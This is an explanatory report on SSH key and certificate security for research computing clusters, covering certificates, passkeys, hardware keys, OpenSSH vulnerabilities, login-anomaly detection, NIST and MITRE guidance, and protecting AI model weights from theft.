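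CSCS gives automated jobs their own accounts, separate from anyone's personal login. CSCS's *Service Accounts* explains how a script logs in:

1. The script sends a stored API key, a long code that identifies the service account, to CSCS.
2. CSCS returns a temporary token.
3. The script uses the token to have its SSH public key signed for one minute.
4. It connects to the cluster. A session that is already open continues after the minute is up, but each new connection needs a new certificate.

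If Ruth's nightly script used this method, a thief who copied only her .ssh directory would get nothing of value. But the script has to be able to read the API key, which is itself a secret that works without a person. Malware that searches environment variables and configuration files, as both LiteLLM stealers did, could well find it. The main advantages are that the key gives access only to the service account and that CSCS can cancel it in one place, whereas nobody could list everywhere an ordinary SSH key's public half was installed.

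CSCS recommends keeping the API key only in the system that runs the automated jobs. For a script that copies results every night, a plain SSH key limited to one command and one source address may be just as safe, because the certificate limits how long a stolen credential works but not what it can do.

### Meta, Netflix and Cloudflare

Facebook, now Meta, was using certificates by early 2017 on a network with thousands of servers and engineers. Facebook's *Scalable and secure access with SSH* describes certificates that carry principals, the names a server checks to decide whether to let someone in. According to Teleport, which sells access software, Facebook also collects real-time logs of the certificates people use to log in.

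Misframe's *Signed SSH Certificates* (2017) describes a smaller company that copied the idea because the central server holding its users' access rights had failed several times, and each time nobody could log in to anything. With certificates, each server can check a login by itself. If the signing authority fails, people with a current certificate can keep working, but nobody can get a new one. A shorter certificate lifetime therefore leaves less time to repair the authority before people lose access.

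Netflix built a certificate authority called BLESS and used it for its own servers, as described in QCon New York's *BLESS*. It ran on Amazon's cloud as a small program that started only when someone requested a signature. According to a copy of the notice on ecosyste.ms, Netflix stopped maintaining it because other certificate tools had become available and Amazon had improved its access management. The decision was not due to any failure of certificates, but a site that still runs BLESS has to find and fix any new security flaws itself.

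OPKSSH doesn't need a separate signing authority. Cloudflare acquired it with the company BastionZero and released the code in March 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare open sources OPKSSH to bring Single Sign-On to SSH* (2025). A user signs in with an identity provider such as Google, which issues a signed statement of who they are. OPKSSH ties this statement to a new SSH key and puts it inside a certificate. A program on the server then checks the provider's signature, the expiry time and whether the user's email address is on the list of allowed users. The key expires after 24 hours by default, according to Heilman's *Open-sourcing OpenPubkey SSH (OPKSSH)*.

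An administrator can read a list of email addresses much more easily than a list of public keys, so Ruth's name would have been easy to find when she left. But anyone who takes over her account with the identity provider can log in to every server that lists her address.

Cloudflare says it is donating the OPKSSH code, not endorsing it, and Heilman doesn't report results from Cloudflare's own servers. OPKSSH has at least one university user. OpenHeartDevelopers' *Log in to an Imperial computer via SSH (OPKSSH)* explains how to use it to reach machines at Imperial College London, and calls signing in "roughly a daily ritual".

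### Hardware-bound keys

A hardware-bound key can safely last for years because nobody can copy it. When Ruth makes one with ssh-keygen, a USB security token creates the private key and keeps it. The file on her disk holds only the information the token needs to find or rebuild the key, and that information is useless without the token. At each login, her SSH client sends the login data to the token, which waits for her to touch it and then signs the data along with a record of the touch. A server can also require a PIN.

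If torchtriton had copied Ruth's .ssh directory, the thief could not have used its contents to log in, because her key is bound to a hardware token. The remaining danger is that an attacker, such as an intruder on the login node, gets her to approve a signature for them. Hardware-bound keys don't suit nightly scripts, which can't touch the token to approve a login, and older SSH servers don't support them. If its certificate authority accepts these keys, a site can also issue short-lived certificates for them.

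OpenSSH has supported security tokens since 2020, but Bäumer and colleagues found that well under 1 percent of the keys they collected were visibly hardware-bound. In *SSH-Passkeys* (2025), Kayali, Schmitt and Roesner blame poor usability for the low uptake of SSH keys in general. Even hardware keys have to be created with ssh-keygen, and OpenSSH doesn't work with the fingerprint readers and security chips built into most laptops and phones.

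Their alternative uses passkeys, the credentials that many websites now offer instead of passwords. A login works like this:

1. Ruth connects with her ordinary SSH client. A module on the server starts a small web server, and a link appears in her terminal.
2. She opens the link in her browser, which checks that the address matches the one for which she registered the passkey.
3. She approves the login with a fingerprint or PIN, and her device signs the server's challenge.
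4. The module checks the signature and tells the SSH server to let her in.

The researchers tested a prototype on 40 computer science undergraduates in Germany and the United States. They randomly assigned half to set up a login with ordinary SSH keys and half with passkeys. Everyone had 20 minutes, and then another 20 with help if they needed it. A student succeeded by finishing in time without a critical error, meaning one that could by itself lead to a break-in.

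| Result | SSH keys | Passkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Students who succeeded | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Security errors per student | 6.95 | 1.15 |
| Critical errors per student | 2.74 | 0.10 |
| Average time for those who finished | 1,306 seconds | 330 seconds |
| Usability score out of 100 | 52.6 | 78.9 |

In the SSH key group, a fifth of the students selected their private key for upload instead of their public key, although everyone had correctly explained the difference beforehand. One student put their private key on a document-sharing site. Fourteen of the 20 students thought they had succeeded when they hadn't.

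Only five of the 20 students protected their key with a passphrase. The other 75 percent did not, compared with 54 percent of the keys stolen from Fugaku. But the students had less reason to protect their keys, which were temporary and for a test server.

The difference between the groups is too large to be due to chance, but the size of the improvement is less certain than the paper suggests. The abstract reports a 90 percent fall in critical errors, the main text reports 95 percent, and the averages in the table give 96 percent. The time comparison may be based on very few people, because the average excludes those who failed and only two students in the SSH key group succeeded by the paper's definition.

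The trial also measured students' first attempt, when ordinary keys are hardest to use, whereas Ruth set hers up years ago. A comparison with NERSC's sshproxy would have been more useful for a research centre, since sshproxy also spares users from making and copying keys by hand.

Kayali and colleagues acknowledge several practical problems. The extra web server gives attackers another target, and a user who loses the only device with a passkey is locked out. A passkey also works for just one web address, but clusters often have several names for the same machine. A person must also complete each login, so automated jobs would still need another method.

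They are too optimistic about agent forwarding. They argue that a user going through an intermediate server could open the destination's link on her own device, so that the server couldn't interfere. If Ruth starts the second connection on a compromised login node, however, the intruder can start a separate login and show her that link instead. The browser would find the right address, Ruth would approve, and the intruder would be logged in as her.

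### Stolen certificates and forged ones

A thief who copies Ruth's private key and certificate can use them until the certificate expires. The attacker behind the October release of LiteLLM was testing stolen cloud credentials about four and a half hours after publishing it. If a thief takes a certificate at a random point in its life and tries it *t* hours later, the chance that it still works is:

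1 − *t*/24 for a 24-hour certificate

A 24-hour certificate stolen at a random point in its lifetime has an 81 percent chance of still being valid four and a half hours later. For one of Isambard-AI's 12-hour certificates, the chance is 63 percent. Certificates of this length therefore give little protection against a thief who uses them the same morning, but they work well against slower thieves and when institutions respond slowly. RIKEN told the other institutions in its network about the Fugaku intrusion 42 hours after confirming it, and any 24-hour certificates the intruder had collected before the confirmation would have expired by the time RIKEN told them.

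This protection doesn't cover open sessions, because the server checks the expiry time only at login. An intruder can log in once and stay connected, a problem that Isambard-AI addresses by banning persistent sessions. An intruder can also leave a program running on the cluster to connect back to them. Malware that stays on Ruth's laptop doesn't need to do this, because it can use the new certificate she fetches each day.

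The signing authority is a more valuable target than any one user. Anyone who copies its private key can make certificates for any account the authority is allowed to sign for, with any expiry time, and use them on every server that trusts the authority. Netflix therefore recommended running BLESS in its own AWS account, so that fewer people could read the signing key or change the program. At Isambard-AI, the authority is one of several services that handle access.

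A site can detect forged certificates by comparing the ones its servers accept with the ones the authority issued. A forger could copy a real serial number, but the key fingerprint would match only if the forger also used the legitimate user's private key. This check works only if the intruder can't alter the authority's records, so the records need to be on a different machine.

If someone steals the signing key, the site has to replace the authority's public key on all its servers. That is still much easier than replacing a line for every user, provided the administrators can reach the servers without relying on the stolen key.

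### The old files

A server configured to trust an authority still accepts ordinary keys, because OpenSSH continues to read authorized_keys unless an administrator turns that off. The same is true of servers that use OPKSSH. The key from Ruth's old laptop would keep working, and an intruder could still add another.

The Cambridge chemistry department's jump host can get users' public keys from the university's code host, so users can replace a key in one place. But according to University of Cambridge's *Network bastion host*, it uses those keys only if it finds no match in the user's own authorized_keys file on the jump host. Someone who removes a stolen key from the code host may therefore leave a working copy in that file, and has to email the support staff to reset it.

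A centre will usually want to run both systems for a few months so that people can switch. It should set a date for turning the old files off and, before then, check the logs for accounts that still log in with plain keys. Many of these will belong to forgotten automated jobs.

### Flaws in the server

Rules about keys also depend on the SSH server enforcing them correctly. A flaw called SplitSSHell, reported in April 2026, let some people with valid certificates log in as root. SecurityWeek explains that the server treated a comma inside a name on the certificate as the start of a second name. An authority that issued a certificate to a single user called "ruth,root" could therefore have given her root access. The flaw affected only setups where authorized_keys lists the names to accept and the certificate authority allows commas in names.

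An attack using this OpenSSH flaw would have looked like a normal login, with no failure in the logs. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in OpenSSH* (2026) rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10 and lists versions before 10.3 as affected. Sites can reduce the risk from similar flaws by having their certificate authority refuse unusual characters.

Another flaw, SSHole, which was unrelated to certificates, became public on 5 November. On some Linux servers, an attacker could log in to an account that had no password by sending a password between 257 and 1,024 bytes long. Accounts used only with SSH keys often have no password, so the flaw affected people who had followed the good advice to use keys instead of passwords.

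The Hacker News' *OpenSSH Issues Emergency Fix for Flaw Letting Long Passwords Bypass SSH Auth* (2026) lists the conditions for an attack:

- The system uses musl, a compact version of the basic C library found in Alpine Linux.
- The SSH server checks passwords without PAM.
- Password logins are on, which is OpenSSH's default.
- At least one other account on the machine does have a password, stored in one of two common formats.

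An attacker who also knew an account name could succeed every time with a single connection. Damien Miller of OpenSSH told administrators to turn off password logins or "disable SSH for these systems IMMEDIATELY". OpenSSH released a fix the same day. Arghire (2026), in *OpenSSH Rushes Patches for 'SSHole' Authentication Bypass*, identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-123158.

Nobody had reported an attack when the fix for the OpenSSH flaw came out. Four days later, botnets and cryptocurrency miners were exploiting the flaw, according to *Hackers Exploiting 'SSHole' Authentication Bypass in OpenSSH* (Arghire, 2026). *Hackers Exploit Decade-Old OpenSSH Flaw to Bypass Linux Logins* (Ahmed, 2026) adds that attackers installed a Python backdoor and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed the attacks.

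Most GPU clusters were probably safe, because their login nodes usually run versions of Linux that don't use musl. A research group is more likely to find the flaw on a small machine running Alpine, or in a container that runs its own SSH server. Ruth's passphrase, security token or 24-hour certificate would not have stopped an attacker there, because the attack didn't require a key. A site that requires keys has no reason to leave password logins on, and turning them off would have blocked the attack even before anyone knew about the flaw.

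### What the server's log shows

By default, OpenSSH's server logs every successful key login with the time, the account, the source address, and the key's type and fingerprint. For a certificate, it also logs the serial number, the authority's fingerprint and an identifier that the authority chose, often the user's name. These details are very useful for shared accounts. With plain keys, the log for the group's dataset account shows which of seven keys someone used, but an administrator needs a separate list to know whose it is.

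Certificates don't make a hijacked agent easier to spot, because the log still doesn't show where a signature came from. The best clue may be outside the log, such as knowing that the key's owner was on a plane at the time.

An intruder who adds their own key is easier to catch, because administrators can set an alert for any key fingerprint that is new to an account. That alert would be useless at NERSC if users get a new key every day. But on a cluster where everyone uses certificates, any login with a plain key is suspicious. Administrators can also check from outside the cluster for keys that attackers are known to use, as Munteanu and colleagues did, but that would miss a key made for one victim.

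An intruder with root on a server can edit its log, and one of the programs found on European clusters in 2020 did so. Servers therefore need to send each log line to another machine immediately, as Facebook's apparently do.

### Hopper and login graphs

An intruder's logins can look normal individually but abnormal as a series. Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) built a detector based on this idea, described in their USENIX Security paper *Hopper*, and tested it on login records from Dropbox.

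Hopper represents machines as points and logins as arrows between them. For each login, it infers which earlier logins probably led to it, and so which user started the chain. It then searches for chains in which someone switches to another user's credentials and reaches a machine that the original user couldn't normally access. When the records don't clearly show who started a chain, Hopper scores how unusual the possible explanations are.

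Hopper detected 94.5 percent of over 300 attacks in 15 months of records with more than 780 million logins, and raised fewer than nine alerts a day on average. Nearly all the attacks were simulations that the researchers added to the records, but one was by a team that the company had employed to test its defences. Earlier methods would have produced nearly eight times as many false alarms to detect the same number of attacks.

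Dropbox had about 1.7 million logins a day in this period, so Hopper raised an alert for roughly one in 190,000. If each alert took ten minutes to review, the nine daily alerts would take an analyst an hour and a half. A large company can spare that time, though a university group with two administrators might not be able to.

The 94.5 percent figure wouldn't apply to the attack on Ruth's agent. An intruder who uses it to go from the research centre to the rented cluster doesn't switch to another user's credentials and reaches a machine that Ruth is allowed to use, so neither of the signs that Hopper looks for is present. The two clusters also belong to different organisations, so neither has a record of the whole chain of logins. Hopper would have been more likely to detect an intruder like the one at Matrix.org, who went from a build machine to root accounts on many of the same organisation's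 servers.

Later detectors have relied more on machine learning. King and Huang's *Euler* (2022) trained a neural network on how connections between machines change over time, then flagged connections to which it gave a low probability. It was tested on public records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that include logins by a security testing team. Those records come mainly from Windows computers in an office network, where people tend to use the same few machines. On a research cluster, people start new projects, share code and get accounts at other centres, so a larger share of unusual logins would be innocent.

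Administrators might do better to set a few fixed rules before trying anything this elaborate. One could be the alert for unexpected SSH connections from compute nodes, and another could flag an account that logs in to thirty machines within a minute. Such rules need no training data, and administrators can explain to a researcher what triggered an alert.

### Seven years or 24 hours

Suppose Ruth makes a key at the start of her doctorate and uses it for seven years. If someone copies it at a random moment in that time, it will work for another three and a half years on average, compared with 12 hours for a 24-hour certificate. Every backup and discarded laptop from those seven years could also contain a working key, whereas if she signed in once a day to get a certificate, at most one would still be valid.

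| Event | Seven-year key | 24-hour certificate |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the key and tries it four and a half hours later | Almost certainly works | Works 81 percent of the time if the certificate was valid when stolen |
| A thief tries it five months later | Works about 94 percent of the time | Never works |
| Someone finds an old backup | May still work | Doesn't work |
| Malware stays on the laptop | Can use the key whenever Ruth unlocks it | Can use the key after each sign-in |
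| An intruder hijacks her forwarded agent | One signature is enough | One signature is enough |
| An intruder adds a key to authorized_keys | Works until someone removes it | Also works, unless the server ignores the file |
| The signing authority is down | No effect | No access once the certificate expires |

The figures for the seven-year key assume that the stolen copy is unencrypted and that nobody notices the theft. They also assume that Ruth always has a valid certificate, which overstates the thief's chance of success. If she signs in at nine every weekday morning, she has no valid certificate from Saturday morning until Monday morning. Someone who copied her files at a random time in the week and tried them four and a half hours later would succeed about 58 percent of the time.

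Certificates make the biggest difference on the day she leaves. When the administrator locked her password that Friday, her old keys kept working. With certificates, the same mistake would have done little harm, as long as the sign-in page used that password and the server ignored her authorized_keys file. She couldn't have signed in to get a new certificate, and her last one would have expired by Saturday morning. The key from the old laptop would therefore have been useless when she came back six months later.

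The centre's certificates would change nothing on the rented cluster, which would still accept the unprotected key that Ruth's jobs used.

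## What standards and threat models ask of AI developers

Ruth's old keys are on clusters run by two organisations, and each has to remove them separately. Published guidance is one of the few things both could follow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued advice on SSH keys and on research clusters, and MITRE catalogues attackers' techniques. NIST's advice rests mostly on expert judgement. MITRE's entries cite reports of real attacks but don't include data on how common each technique is.

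### Finding, owning and removing keys

NIST's most detailed advice on SSH keys comes from Ylonen, Turner and colleagues (2015), in *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)*, also known as NISTIR 7966. It is a set of recommendations, though an appendix links them to SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to apply. For an organisation that has lost track of its keys, the main steps are roughly these:

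1. Move the lists of authorized keys to a place where only root can change them, so that nobody adds more during the clean-up.
2. Record every authorized key, with its server, account and restrictions, and look for the matching private keys.
3. Give each key an owner and a written reason to exist.
4. Watch the logs for 6 to 12 months, including a test of the disaster recovery systems, and remove keys that nobody used or asked to keep.
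5. Limit the remaining keys to certain commands and addresses where possible, and replace them all.

After that, software regularly compares the keys on each server with the approved list and raises an alert about any that nobody approved.

Ylonen and colleagues accept that no organisation will find every private key, because a key is small enough to print on paper and type back in. They treat an authorized key as a possible backdoor if no matching private key has been found. That test makes sense in a bank that manages both ends of a connection, but at a research centre most of the private keys are on laptops that the centre can't search, so nearly every legitimate authorized key would look suspicious.

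The advice on departures would have helped with Ruth. An administrator should remove the person's keys from all servers and replace any private key the person could have copied. For Ruth, that includes any private keys stored in the group's shared dataset account. Her jobs reached the rented cluster with what Ylonen and colleagues call an external key, and replacing it takes coordination with that cluster's administrators.

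They also advise against accounts that both accept key logins and hold a key to somewhere else, because an intruder who gets in can use that key to move on. Ruth's account at the centre did both, as does every account on a cluster where a login script creates keys for jobs. The recommendation is hard to follow on such clusters without changing how jobs start.

Ylonen and colleagues estimate that cleaning up the keys on one server may take several hours. At three hours each, the bank with 15,000 servers would need 45,000 hours, or about 25 years of one person's work. A cluster should take much less time per machine because its nodes share home directories, but someone still has to ask hundreds of researchers what their keys are for.

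Two of the four authors worked for companies that sold key management software, SSH Communications Security and Venafi. The paper cites no data. Its statement that some large enterprises have millions of keys may well be based on the same customers as the counts Ylonen published elsewhere, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Some of the advice is also out of date. Ylonen and colleagues recommend turning off port forwarding, which ProxyJump needs, and don't discuss agent forwarding. They are also wary of OpenSSH certificates, because an administrator can't tell who has access by inspecting the server alone. That is still true, but centres such as NERSC and CSCS can check the signing authority's records instead.

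### Rules for each part of a cluster

Guo and colleagues describe the threats to each of the four zones in NIST's 2024 guide to cluster security, which they call a conceptual guide rather than a checklist. On 4 May 2026, NIST published the final version of SP 800-234, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*. In it, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapt 60 of NIST's general security controls to clusters, taking them from its baseline for systems where a breach would do moderate harm. Many of the authors work at national laboratories, universities and other places that run clusters, so their judgement about what a cluster can tolerate deserves some weight.

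The public draft by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) set out who may log in to each zone and which logs matter most. The table combines this with threats from the 2024 guide.

| Zone | Who may log in | Some of the threats | Priority for logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Administrators | An intruder takes over the scheduler, which acts for every user | 1 |
| Access | All authorised users | Password guessing, hijacked sessions, malicious downloads | 2 |
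| Data storage | Administrators (users only reach the files) | Theft, deletion or corruption of data | 3 |
| Computing | Administrators, and users whose jobs are on that node | Data leaking between users, misuse of the processors | 4 |

Under these rules, an intruder with Ruth's key for jobs inside the cluster could log in only to nodes that the scheduler had assigned to her. The storage rule helps less, because an intruder logged in as Ruth can already access all her files from the login node without entering a storage server.

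The draft also corrects a weakness in the older guide, in which administrators log in to the management zone through the access zone. An administrator who forwarded an agent on that route would expose it on a machine shared with every user. In the draft, the administrators' route to the management zone should not overlap with the users' route.

Users should need a second factor to enter the system, but they may connect between its nodes without one if their identity stays the same. A hijacked agent would therefore still work inside the cluster. It should fail at the rented cluster, which is a separate system with its own entrance. It should also fail at the group's shared account, because Guo and colleagues want a second factor whenever someone changes identity.

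They are fairly lenient about long sessions. They suggest that sites teach users to keep work running in tmux after logging out, which Isambard-AI bans on its login nodes. Sites often set the reauthentication timeout to "infinity" because a shorter timeout can interrupt downloads and interactive work.

The draft's summary table lists no cluster-specific guidance for managing credentials or for removing a departing person's access. The general controls still apply, but an administrator has to read them alongside NISTIR 7966, which explains how they apply to SSH keys. The low priority for logs from compute nodes is also awkward, because an unexpected SSH connection from a compute node is one of the clearer signs of an intruder. Logging only the SSH connections from compute nodes would take very little space.

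### Four entries in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020), last updated in May 2026, lists 23 documented examples of private key theft (technique T1552.004). At least eight involve SSH keys, and the others include browser encryption keys and certificates for Microsoft's login systems. Those eight come from about four groups. Four of the eight concern TeamPCP, the group behind the March compromise of LiteLLM, or malware linked to it. A group called Rocke not only collected keys from an infected machine but also used them to spread its cryptocurrency miner through the network.

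MITRE recommends storing keys in hardware, using strong passphrases and regularly checking who has access. Passphrases offer limited protection against malware such as Ebury, one of MITRE's own examples, which intercepts them.

T1098.004 covers adding a key to authorized_keys. MITRE's *Account Manipulation* (2020) lists six examples, including the hacking group Salt Typhoon, which added keys to network devices. In some clouds, an intruder can also add a key to a virtual machine through the provider's control system, without logging in to the machine. Locking authorized_keys doesn't necessarily prevent this, so MITRE also advises limiting who can change a machine's settings in the cloud. This matters for rented GPUs because the malware in LiteLLM collected cloud credentials as well as SSH keys.

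MITRE ATT&CK classifies an ordinary SSH login with a working credential, stolen or not, as T1021.004. This technique overlaps with SSH hijacking, T1563.001, when an intruder uses Ruth's agent to open a new connection. ATT&CK recommends turning off agent forwarding on systems that don't explicitly need it, and avoiding SSH agents "unless they are properly protected". Avoiding agents could backfire, because Ruth would have to type her passphrase at every login and might well choose a short one or none.

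Security teams can connect this catalogue to NIST's controls. For example, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1098.004 SSH Authorized Keys Mappings* links added keys to the control on managing credentials, one of those for which the cluster draft has no extra guidance. Such a mapping helps a team find gaps but doesn't measure how well a control works.

### From Ruth's laptop to the checkpoint store

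Suppose Ruth still has her original setup and installs a malicious package on her laptop. The attacker can use her unprotected key to log in to the rented cluster, where her home directory contains the token for the checkpoint store.

| Step | What the intruder needs | Control that removes it | Log that might show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy her key (T1552.004) | A key file with no passphrase | A hardware-bound key for Ruth and a separate service account for her script | On the laptop: an unfamiliar program reads .ssh |
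| Or use her agent (T1563.001) | An unlocked key that signs without asking | A key that needs a touch for each signature | On the laptop: an unfamiliar program opens the agent's socket |
| Log in to the rented cluster (T1021.004) | A server that accepts the key alone | A second factor for people, and address and command limits for scripts | On the login node: a login from a new address |
| Add a key there (T1098.004) | Permission to edit authorized_keys | A list of keys that only administrators can change | On the login node: a change to the file, or a new fingerprint |
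| Read the token | A long-lived token in her home directory | A short-lived token for each job | On the cluster: a record of who opened the file, if the site keeps one |
| Download the checkpoints | A token that can read every run from anywhere | Limits on the token's folders and addresses | At the store: a new address or an unusually large download |

An intruder who wants only one copy of the checkpoints doesn't need to add a key, so an alert on authorized_keys might never go off. If the intruder uses the agent from Ruth's laptop, the login also comes from her usual address. A second factor helps less while malware is running on the laptop, because the malware may be able to use a connection Ruth has just opened.

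The intruder needs the token on every version of this route, so the research group should restrict the token first. Ruth's jobs need a token that can read as well as write, because a job that crashes has to read its last checkpoint to resume. But they rarely need to read all of the group's checkpoints. A token that works only for one run, from the cluster's addresses, and for the length of the job would expose much less, though the intruder could still use it from inside the cluster while the job was running.

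The logs belong to different organisations. Ruth's employer may monitor the laptop, the GPU provider has the login records, and another company may run the store. Someone reviewing only one of these logs could easily miss the intrusion. The store's log is the best place for a simple alert, because copying a whole model moves a lot of data.

### Keeping weights away from people with cluster access

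A cluster login doesn't have to include access to the model weights. If a researcher only wants to send prompts to a model, a separate service can load the weights and return the answers. Her account then doesn't need permission to read the weight files, so someone who steals her SSH key can't read them through her account either. This protection fails if the intruder gains root on a machine that can read the files.

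Training is harder to separate because Ruth's code runs in the same program as the weights and has to read and change them. Malicious code there can copy them too. The same applies to much research on a model's internal workings. For these jobs, a developer can limit where the program may connect and how much data may leave.

The main threat model for this problem is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. It describes 38 ways to attack a developer and proposes five security levels. The first level should stop amateurs, and the second should stop professionals looking for easy targets. The third should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth should stop ordinary operations by leading state-backed hackers, and the fifth should stop their highest-priority operations.

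Nevo and colleagues advise developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people who can access them, and make it hard to extract weights through the interfaces that people use. Ruth's group does roughly the opposite, since two clusters hold a token that can fetch every checkpoint. The security levels rest on expert judgement and past attacks. The most important test, whether companies at a given level actually keep out the attackers it is meant for, hasn't been done.

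Some developers have since adopted parts of this approach. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's security levels to recommend how well to secure models with particular dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic announced security measures for its most capable model at the time, including a requirement that two people approve access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

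The speed limit works because weights are large. The time needed to copy a model is:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. At one gigabit per second, an intruder could copy it in a little over two hours. Limiting outbound traffic to ten megabits per second would stretch that to about nine days, and someone typing commands over SSH would hardly notice the limit. Such a limit is particularly useful against SSH because a network monitor can't read encrypted traffic but can still count the bytes. The limit does inconvenience researchers who need to move large results out, and an intruder who can stay for nine days can still copy the whole model.

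If Anthropic applies the two-person rule to every route to the weights, one engineer's stolen key isn't enough to read them. But an outsider can't tell from these announcements how engineers log in to the clusters, whether they can use agent forwarding, or what a job that has already loaded the weights is allowed to do. A company has some reason to keep these details private, since they would help an attacker. Its silence about SSH is therefore only weak evidence of bad practice, though it gives no reason to assume good practice. An outside assessor could check these points and publish only whether the company passed.

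### Should developers ban forwarding and permanent keys?

People who want to ban agent forwarding, as Matrix.org did after its break-in, argue that prompts don't reliably stop an intruder with root. They also argue that administrators find a ban easier to explain and check than a list of permitted destinations.

The argument against permanent keys is that people forget to remove them.

Researchers facing a ban on agent forwarding can reasonably answer that they still have to fetch code and move large files from the remote machine, and that nobody is there to sign in for nightly jobs. The warning about repeated sign-ins in the draft of SP 800-234 supports part of their case. A ban can also weaken security if people respond by copying their private keys to the cluster.

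I would ban forwarding by default on shared login nodes, but only after giving people another way to fetch code and copy data.

Developers can fetch code with a key that can read only one repository, and copy files through a restricted transfer account. Exceptions should name a person, a destination and an end date, because one without an end date is likely to outlast the project it was granted for.

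The rule on permanent keys should be different for people and scripts. People can sign in once a day, as they already do at NERSC and CSCS. For unattended jobs, Ylonen and colleagues recommend an SSH key over a stored password, because a server can limit the key to one command and one source address. A key for nightly transfers that has both limits and a named owner is a much smaller risk than the unrestricted key in Ruth's home directory, even if neither expires.
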